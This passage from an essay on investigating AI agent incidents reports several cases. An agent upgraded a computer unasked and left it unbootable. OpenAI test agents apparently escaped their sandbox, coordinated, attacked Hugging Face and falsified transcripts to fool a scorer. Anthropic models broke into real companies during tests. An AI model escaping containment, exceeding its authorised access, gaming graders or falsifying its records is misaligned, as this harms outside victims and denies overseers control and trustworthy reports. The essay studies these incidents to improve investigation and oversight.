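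Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode* reproduces Shlegeris's account of what happened next. He walked away, forgot about the agent, and returned ten minutes later to find that it had upgraded much of the desktop's software, including the kernel, the core of the operating system. It had also edited the settings of GRUB, the program that starts the operating system. He was "amused enough to just let it continue", and the computer would no longer start.

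Neowin also reports that Shlegeris had asked the agent to update software and configure security settings, but the log shows that he asked it only to connect. It is harder to establish why the agent continued and which of its actions disabled the computer.

| Hypothesis | Kind of cause | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standing instructions discouraged the agent from stopping | System | They told it to include a command in almost every message and to continue rather than ask for help | Rerunning the agent without those lines |
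| The desktop's login message prompted the upgrade | Contextual | It announced that 227 updates were available | Rerunning the agent without that message |
| The agent misread the request as a call for maintenance | Cognitive | It proposed further checks as soon as it had connected | Any reasoning text, and reruns with a more explicit request |
| A time limit left the upgrade half finished | System | The scaffolding stopped commands after 15 seconds, which interrupted an early check for updates | The desktop's own record of software installations |
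| The agent's change to GRUB was wrong | Cognitive | It made the change shortly before the computer failed | The settings before and after, and the error on the screen |

The standing instructions probably best explain why the agent continued. They required the agent to run a command unless it needed to wait for the user, so it had to find something else to do after it finished. They also let it install software without asking. The login message is a weaker explanation, because the agent ran nine other commands on the desktop before it looked for updates.

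Shlegeris could have gathered most of this evidence himself, since he wrote the instructions, kept the log and owned both computers. But his post refers to the model only as "Claude", which doesn't identify the version, and only Anthropic could keep that version available.

### Replaying a failure

Investigators can test such hypotheses by replaying the incident with one thing changed and comparing failure rates. They need the same model version, instructions, tool results and settings, including the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

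When investigators rerun an agent, recorded tool results are enough only until it does something the original agent didn't do. If it opens a file that the original agent never opened, the log doesn't contain the file's contents. Investigators then need a working copy of the original agent's environment, such as a simulated desktop with the same 227 pending updates.

Suppose investigators run Shlegeris's agent 200 times with the original instructions, and in 12 runs (6 per cent) it upgrades the desktop without being asked. They then delete the instruction to continue rather than ask, and in another 200 runs it does so once (0.5 per cent). If the deleted instruction made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. The instruction was therefore very probably a contributing factor.

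The size of the effect is much less certain. With one more failure in the second set, the original failure rate would be six times the new one instead of 12 times. Investigators who try dozens of changes will also find some that seem to help by luck, so they should retest any promising change with fresh runs. They should also test changes in combination, since two instructions that are harmless separately may cause failures together.

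Rare failures need far more runs. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is 0.999 to the power *n*. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If an agent fails on average once in 1,000 runs, investigators need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. With 200 runs, the chance is only 18 per cent. For other failure rates, the number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the rate. Even 3,000 runs without a failure would not show that the agent is safe. If its true failure rate were just under one in 1,000 and people used it a million times a day, it could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day.

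Investigators need to see a rare failure more than once to compare two versions of the instructions. To collect 12 failures, as in the example, they would need about 12,000 runs of the original version alone. At ten minutes each, those runs would take 2,000 hours of running time, although many could be done at once. Investigators could save time by starting each run just before the suspected decision, provided they had the complete transcript up to that point.

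### What a tamper-evident log proves

Replay is only as good as the log behind it, and the company under investigation often controls the log. One safeguard is to link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. In the design described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), each entry's hash covers its content, its sequence number and the previous entry's hash. This invented log uses shortened hashes:

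| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the contract | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Emailed the contract to a newspaper | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Deleted the draft email | b94a | 20f3 |

If someone changes "a newspaper" to "the client" in entry 2, an investigator who recomputes the entry's hash will not get b94a. If that person also replaces the hash, it will no longer match the copy stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 would leave a gap in the numbering.

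Someone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recompute every later hash to produce a consistent false chain. Investigators can detect this only if another party saved the chain's latest hash before the alteration. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes publishing such hashes on a blockchain, but also accepts other methods, such as a trusted timestamping service. It warns that if the operator runs the log, others must still trust the operator.

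Hash chains can also reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and preserving evidence. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the operator can permanently erase old personal content without breaking the chain. Investigators can still verify that an action took place and what the system decided.

The greater weakness is that a hash can't show that an entry was true or that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed, chained log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail server recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used its account.

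Zhao also cites a test by Dai and colleagues (2026), who made 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, but a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. Agents have also produced records of fake tool calls in a real incident, as Haldar notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*.

Zhao therefore wants a second system, outside the agent's control, to record every important action. For emails, this could be the mail server. Shlegeris's desktop kept its own logs, but the agent could run commands there with administrator rights, so it could probably have altered the logs.

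Investigators also need an independent record of approvals. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that someone using the account apparently clicked a button. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the company's rule, but if the log is missing, Zhao would call the question undecidable rather than assume a violation.

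Disproving a company's claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. For example, one unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approves every email, but supporting that claim requires a record of every email and every approval. European rules will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events from December 2027 at the earliest, but the rules don't specify which records would settle such a claim.

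### The chain of thought as evidence

Logs record what an agent did, but investigators also want to know why. The obvious place to look is its chain of thought, where the agent sometimes states its plan. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that described in its reasoning how it would cheat on a test.

A study of EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what an agent's reasoning text could add to an investigation. Attackers could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The public record doesn't show which happened, but the reasoning text might.

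However, a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

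Young extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. Of the 41,832 runs, 5,976 had no hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly higher for larger models.

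These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's main figures come from one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4. A second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For hints that cited a professor, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent on Young's main measure, nearly twice its 2025 result. The difference may be because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed or his judge was more lenient. Young ran each question only once with each hint, so some changes of answer may have been due to chance.

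*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for answer B, and those arguments might then determine its answer. But an investigator reading them would still miss the professor's influence, which may be the factor that needs correcting.

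A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the behaviour changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests, devised by Lanham and colleagues:

- ask for the answer without any reasoning
- insert a mistake into the reasoning
- reword the reasoning without changing its meaning
- replace the reasoning with meaningless filler

If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake or filler in the reasoning, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors to see whether they affect what the model writes next, and links the result to the task's difficulty.

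Investigators can add these tests to a replay. Just before Shlegeris's agent looked for updates, it wrote that it would check whether any were pending, but gave no reason. Investigators could replace that sentence with a statement that the task was finished, then count how often the agent still upgraded the computer. If it did so as often as with the original sentence, that sentence probably had little influence on the upgrade.

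Explanations written after an event are weaker evidence than records made during it. A model can write a convincing explanation from the transcript without revealing what caused its action, so the PocketOS agent's reply about the deletion, which HotHardware calls a confession, may not reveal the cause. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which says that the agent misinterpreted a routine task, is an AI-generated summary, so it shouldn't count as a finding on cause either.

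Investigators should therefore treat a chain of thought like testimony and look for other evidence that supports it. They still need the full text, because a model's final answer often reveals even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers.

### How much access investigators need

| Access | What investigators can learn | What they still can't establish |
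|---|---|---|
| Queries to the current public model | Whether it shows similar behaviour now | Whether the version in the incident behaved the same way |
| Queries to the preserved version, with control over instructions and tool results | Failure rates, and which changes affect them | Which internal processes or training caused the behaviour |
| Partial internal access, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely the harmful action was at a given moment | What led the model to assign that probability |
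| The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted | Which internal features affect the behaviour | Which training data or rewards produced those features |
| Training data, reward signals and change logs | Whether training encouraged the behaviour, and when it changed | Reasons for decisions that nobody recorded |
| Staff | What they knew, which warnings they discussed and where other records are | Whether their memories are accurate, without documents to compare |

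Partial access could make rare failures much easier to investigate. If a model was choosing between two commands, investigators might be able to read the probability of the harmful one from a single run instead of waiting for it to appear in thousands of runs. This works best when the agent could cause the harm in only a few ways, because each wording or series of actions has its own probability.

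With the weights, investigators can run more direct tests, such as suppressing an internal feature to see whether the failure disappears. But researchers understand only part of what happens inside these models, so investigators may still be unable to explain a failure. For many incidents, the preserved version and a complete log would probably be more useful than the weights.

Training records matter most when the same failure appears in many settings. Investigators would also need them to judge how far to trust the model's chain of thought. Graders may have seen the model's reasoning during training, as happened at OpenAI, and the transcript of one incident can't show whether they did.

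Companies have good reason not to hand over a model's weights, because thieves or competitors could use them to run the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at the company's offices or through a restricted connection, with technical support, and reserving the deepest access for severe incidents. That would protect the weights, but investigators would depend on the company's equipment, as they did in Boeing's simulator. Investigators would need to choose their own tests, confirm that they were running the right version and keep the results.

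## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face: outside investigators inside the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran its own investigation and also let three outsiders study the agents' transcripts at its offices. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, carried out this outside inquiry with Redwood Research and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators could check far more than readers of a company postmortem can, but OpenAI chose the period they examined, supplied their data and could remove non-public information from their report.

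### The attack

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

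OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July, some of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, and agents also reached the internet. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

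Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's network led its staff to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had stored. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and so discovered that its own agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

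### Four accounts of the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first account of the attack. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, so it could describe how the agents got in and spread. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on or what they were trying to do.

In a preliminary post on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named the models and said they were trying to get the test's solutions. On 26 August it published the technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR published its report the same day.

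| Account | Evidence behind it | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Logs of its own systems | How the intruder got in and spread | Whose agents they were, and why they attacked |
| OpenAI, 21 July | A preliminary internal review | The models involved and a first explanation of their motive | The message board and the earlier warnings |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Its own logs, transcripts and training records | A timeline from April to July and an explanation based on training | Why staff did not act on the earlier warnings |
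| METR and Redwood Research, 26 August | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | How the agents reasoned and cooperated, and that some falsified records | Training, OpenAI's response and everything outside the agreed dates |

The evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is very strong because it comes from two companies' separate records. Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The later accounts also agree closely on timing. METR puts the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at around 9:40 a.m. on 10 July and the first commands on a Hugging Face server at around 4 p.m. the next day. OpenAI gives 9:41 a.m. and 4:07 p.m. METR relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details, so this agreement is a weaker check than it looks.

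OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ more on the motive. In July OpenAI wrote that the models wanted to obtain solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. They already had the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they had developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They spent days looking for a way to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

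OpenAI accepts in its August summary that many agents kept attacking for this reason, although the technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The technical report doesn't identify those findings, so readers can't tell how much of OpenAI's account CrowdStrike checked. The report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to help OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep an expert's work confidential in case of a lawsuit.

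### What OpenAI let the outsiders do

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyse the data with OpenAI's models.

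The agreement limited them to seven questions, the last of which OpenAI had asked them to add.

| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | The research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol in a small minority of cases |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the specified flaw; other agents later sent them assignments |
| What were the key actions, and in what order? | A detailed sequence from the first messages on 8 July to the loss of access on 13 July |
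| How did the agents reason, and how did this change? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help their peers and the group's effort to cheat |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Many tried to deceive the automated scorer or evade security checks; few showed any interest in deceiving people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on projects that involved dozens or hundreds of agents |
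| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

OpenAI's data support the last finding. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Tasks from this group made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so a task in the group was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task.

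OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June, when a model first gained administrator access to the internal service, to 13 July, when the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. These dates make sense for an inquiry limited to the attacks on Hugging Face, but they exclude the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own research network, which continued until 19 July. Even within the period, the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July.

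The outside investigators could request data and question OpenAI's staff, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main research model. OpenAI had blocked access to the model after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the published report to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Readers therefore at least know that the investigators saw what was missing and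 did not think it changed the findings.

### Checking whether the data were complete

The investigators' first problem was that OpenAI had selected their evidence. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could not tell how much was missing, even though these transcripts would have been enough to write a convincing account.

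They tested this with a second set of records, the messages that agents had left on the board. They took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. A later search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

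OpenAI responded with nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had used a simpler rule to select them, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. The investigators repeated their test on the combined set of about 1,300.

| Result for each sampled message | Number |
|---|---|
| They found the agent and the action that posted the message | 93 |
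| They found the probable agent, but not the action | 6 |
| They found neither | 1 |

From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 per cent of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity. A sample of 100 leaves some room for error. If missing agents had sent 5 per cent of the messages, a sample of that size would contain at most one of their messages about 4 per cent of the time. But the improvement over the first dataset is far too large to be due to chance.

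Some of the gaps came from resets, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased everything added to its transcript since then. One agent reasoned about finding messages on the board that it had written but did not remember.

The test also relies on the copy of the message board being complete. OpenAI made that copy on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the service to alter the board. The investigators found attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board much. However, the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July, when the board would have been easiest to alter.

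The investigators also had to work out when events happened, since each transcript gave only approximate start and end times. Agents sometimes saw the real time while working, for example in a reply from a website, and the investigators used those times to estimate when the steps in between happened. If an agent saw 2:00 p.m. at step 100 and 2:30 p.m. at step 160, then step 120, a third of the way between them, probably happened at about 2:10.

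To check the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, which agreed with the reconstruction to within a few minutes. The method was less reliable near the beginning and end of a transcript, where known times were scarce. An error of hours there could reverse the order of two events and make an effect look like a cause.

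These checks changed the findings. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records until their third visit, when they had the fuller dataset.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain entries that misstate an agent's action or its result. The agents were trying to convince an imagined scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as a harmless command that appears to have returned the wrong word.

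This is a new problem for accident investigation, because a damaged flight recorder may lose data but the aircraft does not alter it. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because these entries were false when they were written.

The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, though they could not rule it out. They argue that agents would probably have produced some intermediate cases before they learned to hide their tampering completely. That is reasonable, but their automated search missed some falsified entries they already knew about, so it could have missed intermediate cases too. Neither of METR's two main sources of data came from Hugging Face, whose logs would make a better check because OpenAI's agents had no reason to falsify them to impress a scorer. Investigators could take a random sample of the 17,000 logged actions and see whether each appears in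 a transcript.

OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which seems to contradict METR's finding of false entries in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI was describing only attempts during training. If neither explanation holds, OpenAI's monitors could be reading false records, so the company should say which logs it meant.

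### Using AI models as investigators' assistants

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents.

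Hugging Face had done the same. Its own AI tools helped detect the intrusion, and AI agents then reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. METR's investigators were similarly blocked at OpenAI until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with those safeguards off.

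The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as tampering with records or trying to warn people. This choice is awkward because agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The model labelled the relevant passages, and other AI agents then studied the most important ones and wrote up their findings. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but their AI assistants produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to check everything.

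The investigators caught several mistakes by the assistants. One assistant overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A more worrying mistake was in an assistant's summary of what one agent had done. The agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second assistant to review the incident, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action.

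The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They warn that they might not have noticed if it had, and that reading the transcripts could have made the model more inclined to side with the attackers. Ordinary bias is probably the more immediate danger. An assistant that adopts the point of view of each agent it reads about will make every agent look more reasonable, and an investigator who reads only the summaries will not notice the bias.

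This affects some findings more than others. The finding that about 700 agents joined the attack is unlikely to be badly wrong, because the messages and actions support it. The finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving people depends much more on how the assistant interpreted the agents' reasoning, and the investigators say their search could have missed stronger examples.

A second model from another developer would help, because it would be less likely to miss the same cases as the first. OpenAI might not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a model with public weights on its own computers. Investigators could also add invented examples of deception to copies of the transcripts and count how many the assistant finds. If it found only 60 of 100, they could put little trust in its report of "very few cases". Even with both checks, people would still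 need to read original transcripts, including some chosen at random.

### What training may have taught the agents

The seven questions cover what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons. In a post shortly before the agreement, METR had proposed that investigators also ask whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how OpenAI's training had led to the behaviour and could correct it. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded all three.

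The attack may be part of a pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents faked results, escaped from a test environment or did something their users did not want. METR wants companies to track such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Those researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

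OpenAI did examine training itself, using AI monitors to search the records of millions of past runs. Its technical report describes several habits that training had rewarded. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use. They also shared more data with one another through unauthorised channels. OpenAI thinks the sharing began because it had trained models to work together using an approved tool, and they applied the habit elsewhere.

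OpenAI's account of the cause is plausible, and the company had little reason to invent one that reflects so badly on it. But the evidence is mostly a correlation. The behaviour became more common as training went on, and OpenAI found cases in which training rewarded it. OpenAI does not report training a similar model without the faulty exercises to see whether it behaved better. It also published charts for only part of the training, and outsiders have no data to check them against.

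Access to the main model would have let investigators test some of these ideas without retraining. They could have given it only solvable tasks, or removed the message board, and counted how often it still tried to leave its environment. They could also have tested versions saved at different stages of training to find out when the behaviour first appeared. OpenAI had a good reason to restrict a model that had just attacked another company. But it encrypted the model instead of deleting it, so a later inquiry could still run these tests in a sealed environment.

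OpenAI reports one test of its safeguards, in which models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. This suggests that the lack of these safeguards was a contributing factor, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how many runs it made.

OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This resembles Uber's replay of the Tempe crash with newer software. OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, so success on this incident is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. The older monitors had not been running on these tests.

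### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem well before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of unauthorised internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
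- On 5 July, after the service had failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and restarted the tests two days later.

The agents had a new message board within about a day of the restart.

The technical report says that the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their colleagues had identified it eight days earlier, on 27 June, but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. In terms of Leveson's control model, the people with the power to keep the tests closed did not get the information they needed from the people below them.

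The earlier activity had also reached Hugging Face, where agents in a training run used exposed user credentials without permission to create a repository on 26 May. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack six weeks later, but a thorough response to the May incident might have prevented that attack.

OpenAI now admits that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. It has promised clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test. But it has not explained what the May team reported, to whom, or why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. It says it is still reviewing these decisions. METR could not investigate them, because the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and much of the activity fell outside the agreed dates. In the Boeing and Uber cases, investigators found that decisions of this kind were among the most important causes.

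One event inside the agreed dates is also unexplained. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The attack then began to wind down. METR suspects that something outside the agents shut them down but could not find out what. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention the stoppage, although OpenAI is the most likely to have records that would explain it.

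### Whether this was an independent investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, where readers generally praised the investigators but criticised the terms they worked under. They objected that three people had too little time, that OpenAI had excluded the questions about causes, and that the investigators had to rely on a model involved in the attack. One commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people again. The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if companies would not agree.

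The comparison with the NTSB is fair. The NTSB could cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation, whereas OpenAI, the company under investigation, controlled the investigators' access. OpenAI also made redactions and commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of the investigators' drafts.

But some of the criticism goes too far. OpenAI extended the visits when the investigators showed that their data were incomplete, and gave them unredacted transcripts that contradicted its first account of the motive. A company that only wanted a favourable report could have stopped after the first two days, since the investigators had offered to publish with the smaller dataset as long as they could describe its limits.

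METR is unusually open about the pressure it was under. It writes that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It admits that these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can't tell which decisions were affected. The factual findings are probably sound, since the report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, but its praise of the company deserves less weight.

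METR's main defence is that OpenAI's cooperation "sets a strong precedent". No law required the company to admit outside investigators, and without their visits the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its agents' reasoning. Anthropic later gave outside investigators wider access, which lends this argument some support. But a precedent can also set a low standard. Another company could cite this inquiry to justify offering only six days, a list of approved questions and no access to the model. It could also refuse any access, and METR could not compel it to cooperate.

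### Demands that OpenAI cannot decline as easily

OpenAI had been under pressure to say more since July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence.

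The August reports gave some of the requested details, but they contain only short excerpts from the transcripts and messages. OpenAI has good reason not to publish the rest, which includes working attack methods and data from Hugging Face. It could still let more researchers study the material under supervision, as it let METR do.

State attorneys general and the Senate have also made demands of OpenAI, and both can usually enforce them with subpoenas. California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. To argue foreseeability, the state will probably rely on the warnings in May, June and early July. If the case reaches discovery, California could ask for the internal messages about those warnings and question the people who wrote them. A settlement could end the case before the public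 sees any of this evidence.

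## Anthropic's review of its own tests and the wider access it gave outside investigators

Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents within days of their first commands on its servers. By then, Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic did not know. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its old test records after OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 what its own agents had done.

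### What the searches found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the first search, which covered 141,006 test runs where Claude could have reached the internet. Staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500.

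In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the test environments.

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so in four separate runs it attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database of real records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
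- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The assessment also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, a detail Anthropic had left out of its July report.

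Anthropic's July search missed the January break-in because it relied on AI agents, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering material for an outside inquiry by METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

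That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first scan could also miss harm that a model did inside Anthropic's network without accessing the internet. The assessment excludes another incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

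### Months to discover, days to notify

| Incident | Happened | Found | Anthropic notified those affected | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | Six to eight months | Less than six weeks |
| Earliest of those reported in July | April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July | 12 to 16 weeks | Three days |

Anthropic's July report gives no dates for the later incidents it covers. The company sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July but had reached only two by the time it published. Neither of those two had noticed the break-in. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

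Almost all of the delay arose because nobody looked at the records, and when staff did, the review took a day. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so live monitoring would have had plenty of time to catch it. The delay also mattered to the victims, because a company that doesn't know about a theft has no reason to change its stolen passwords.

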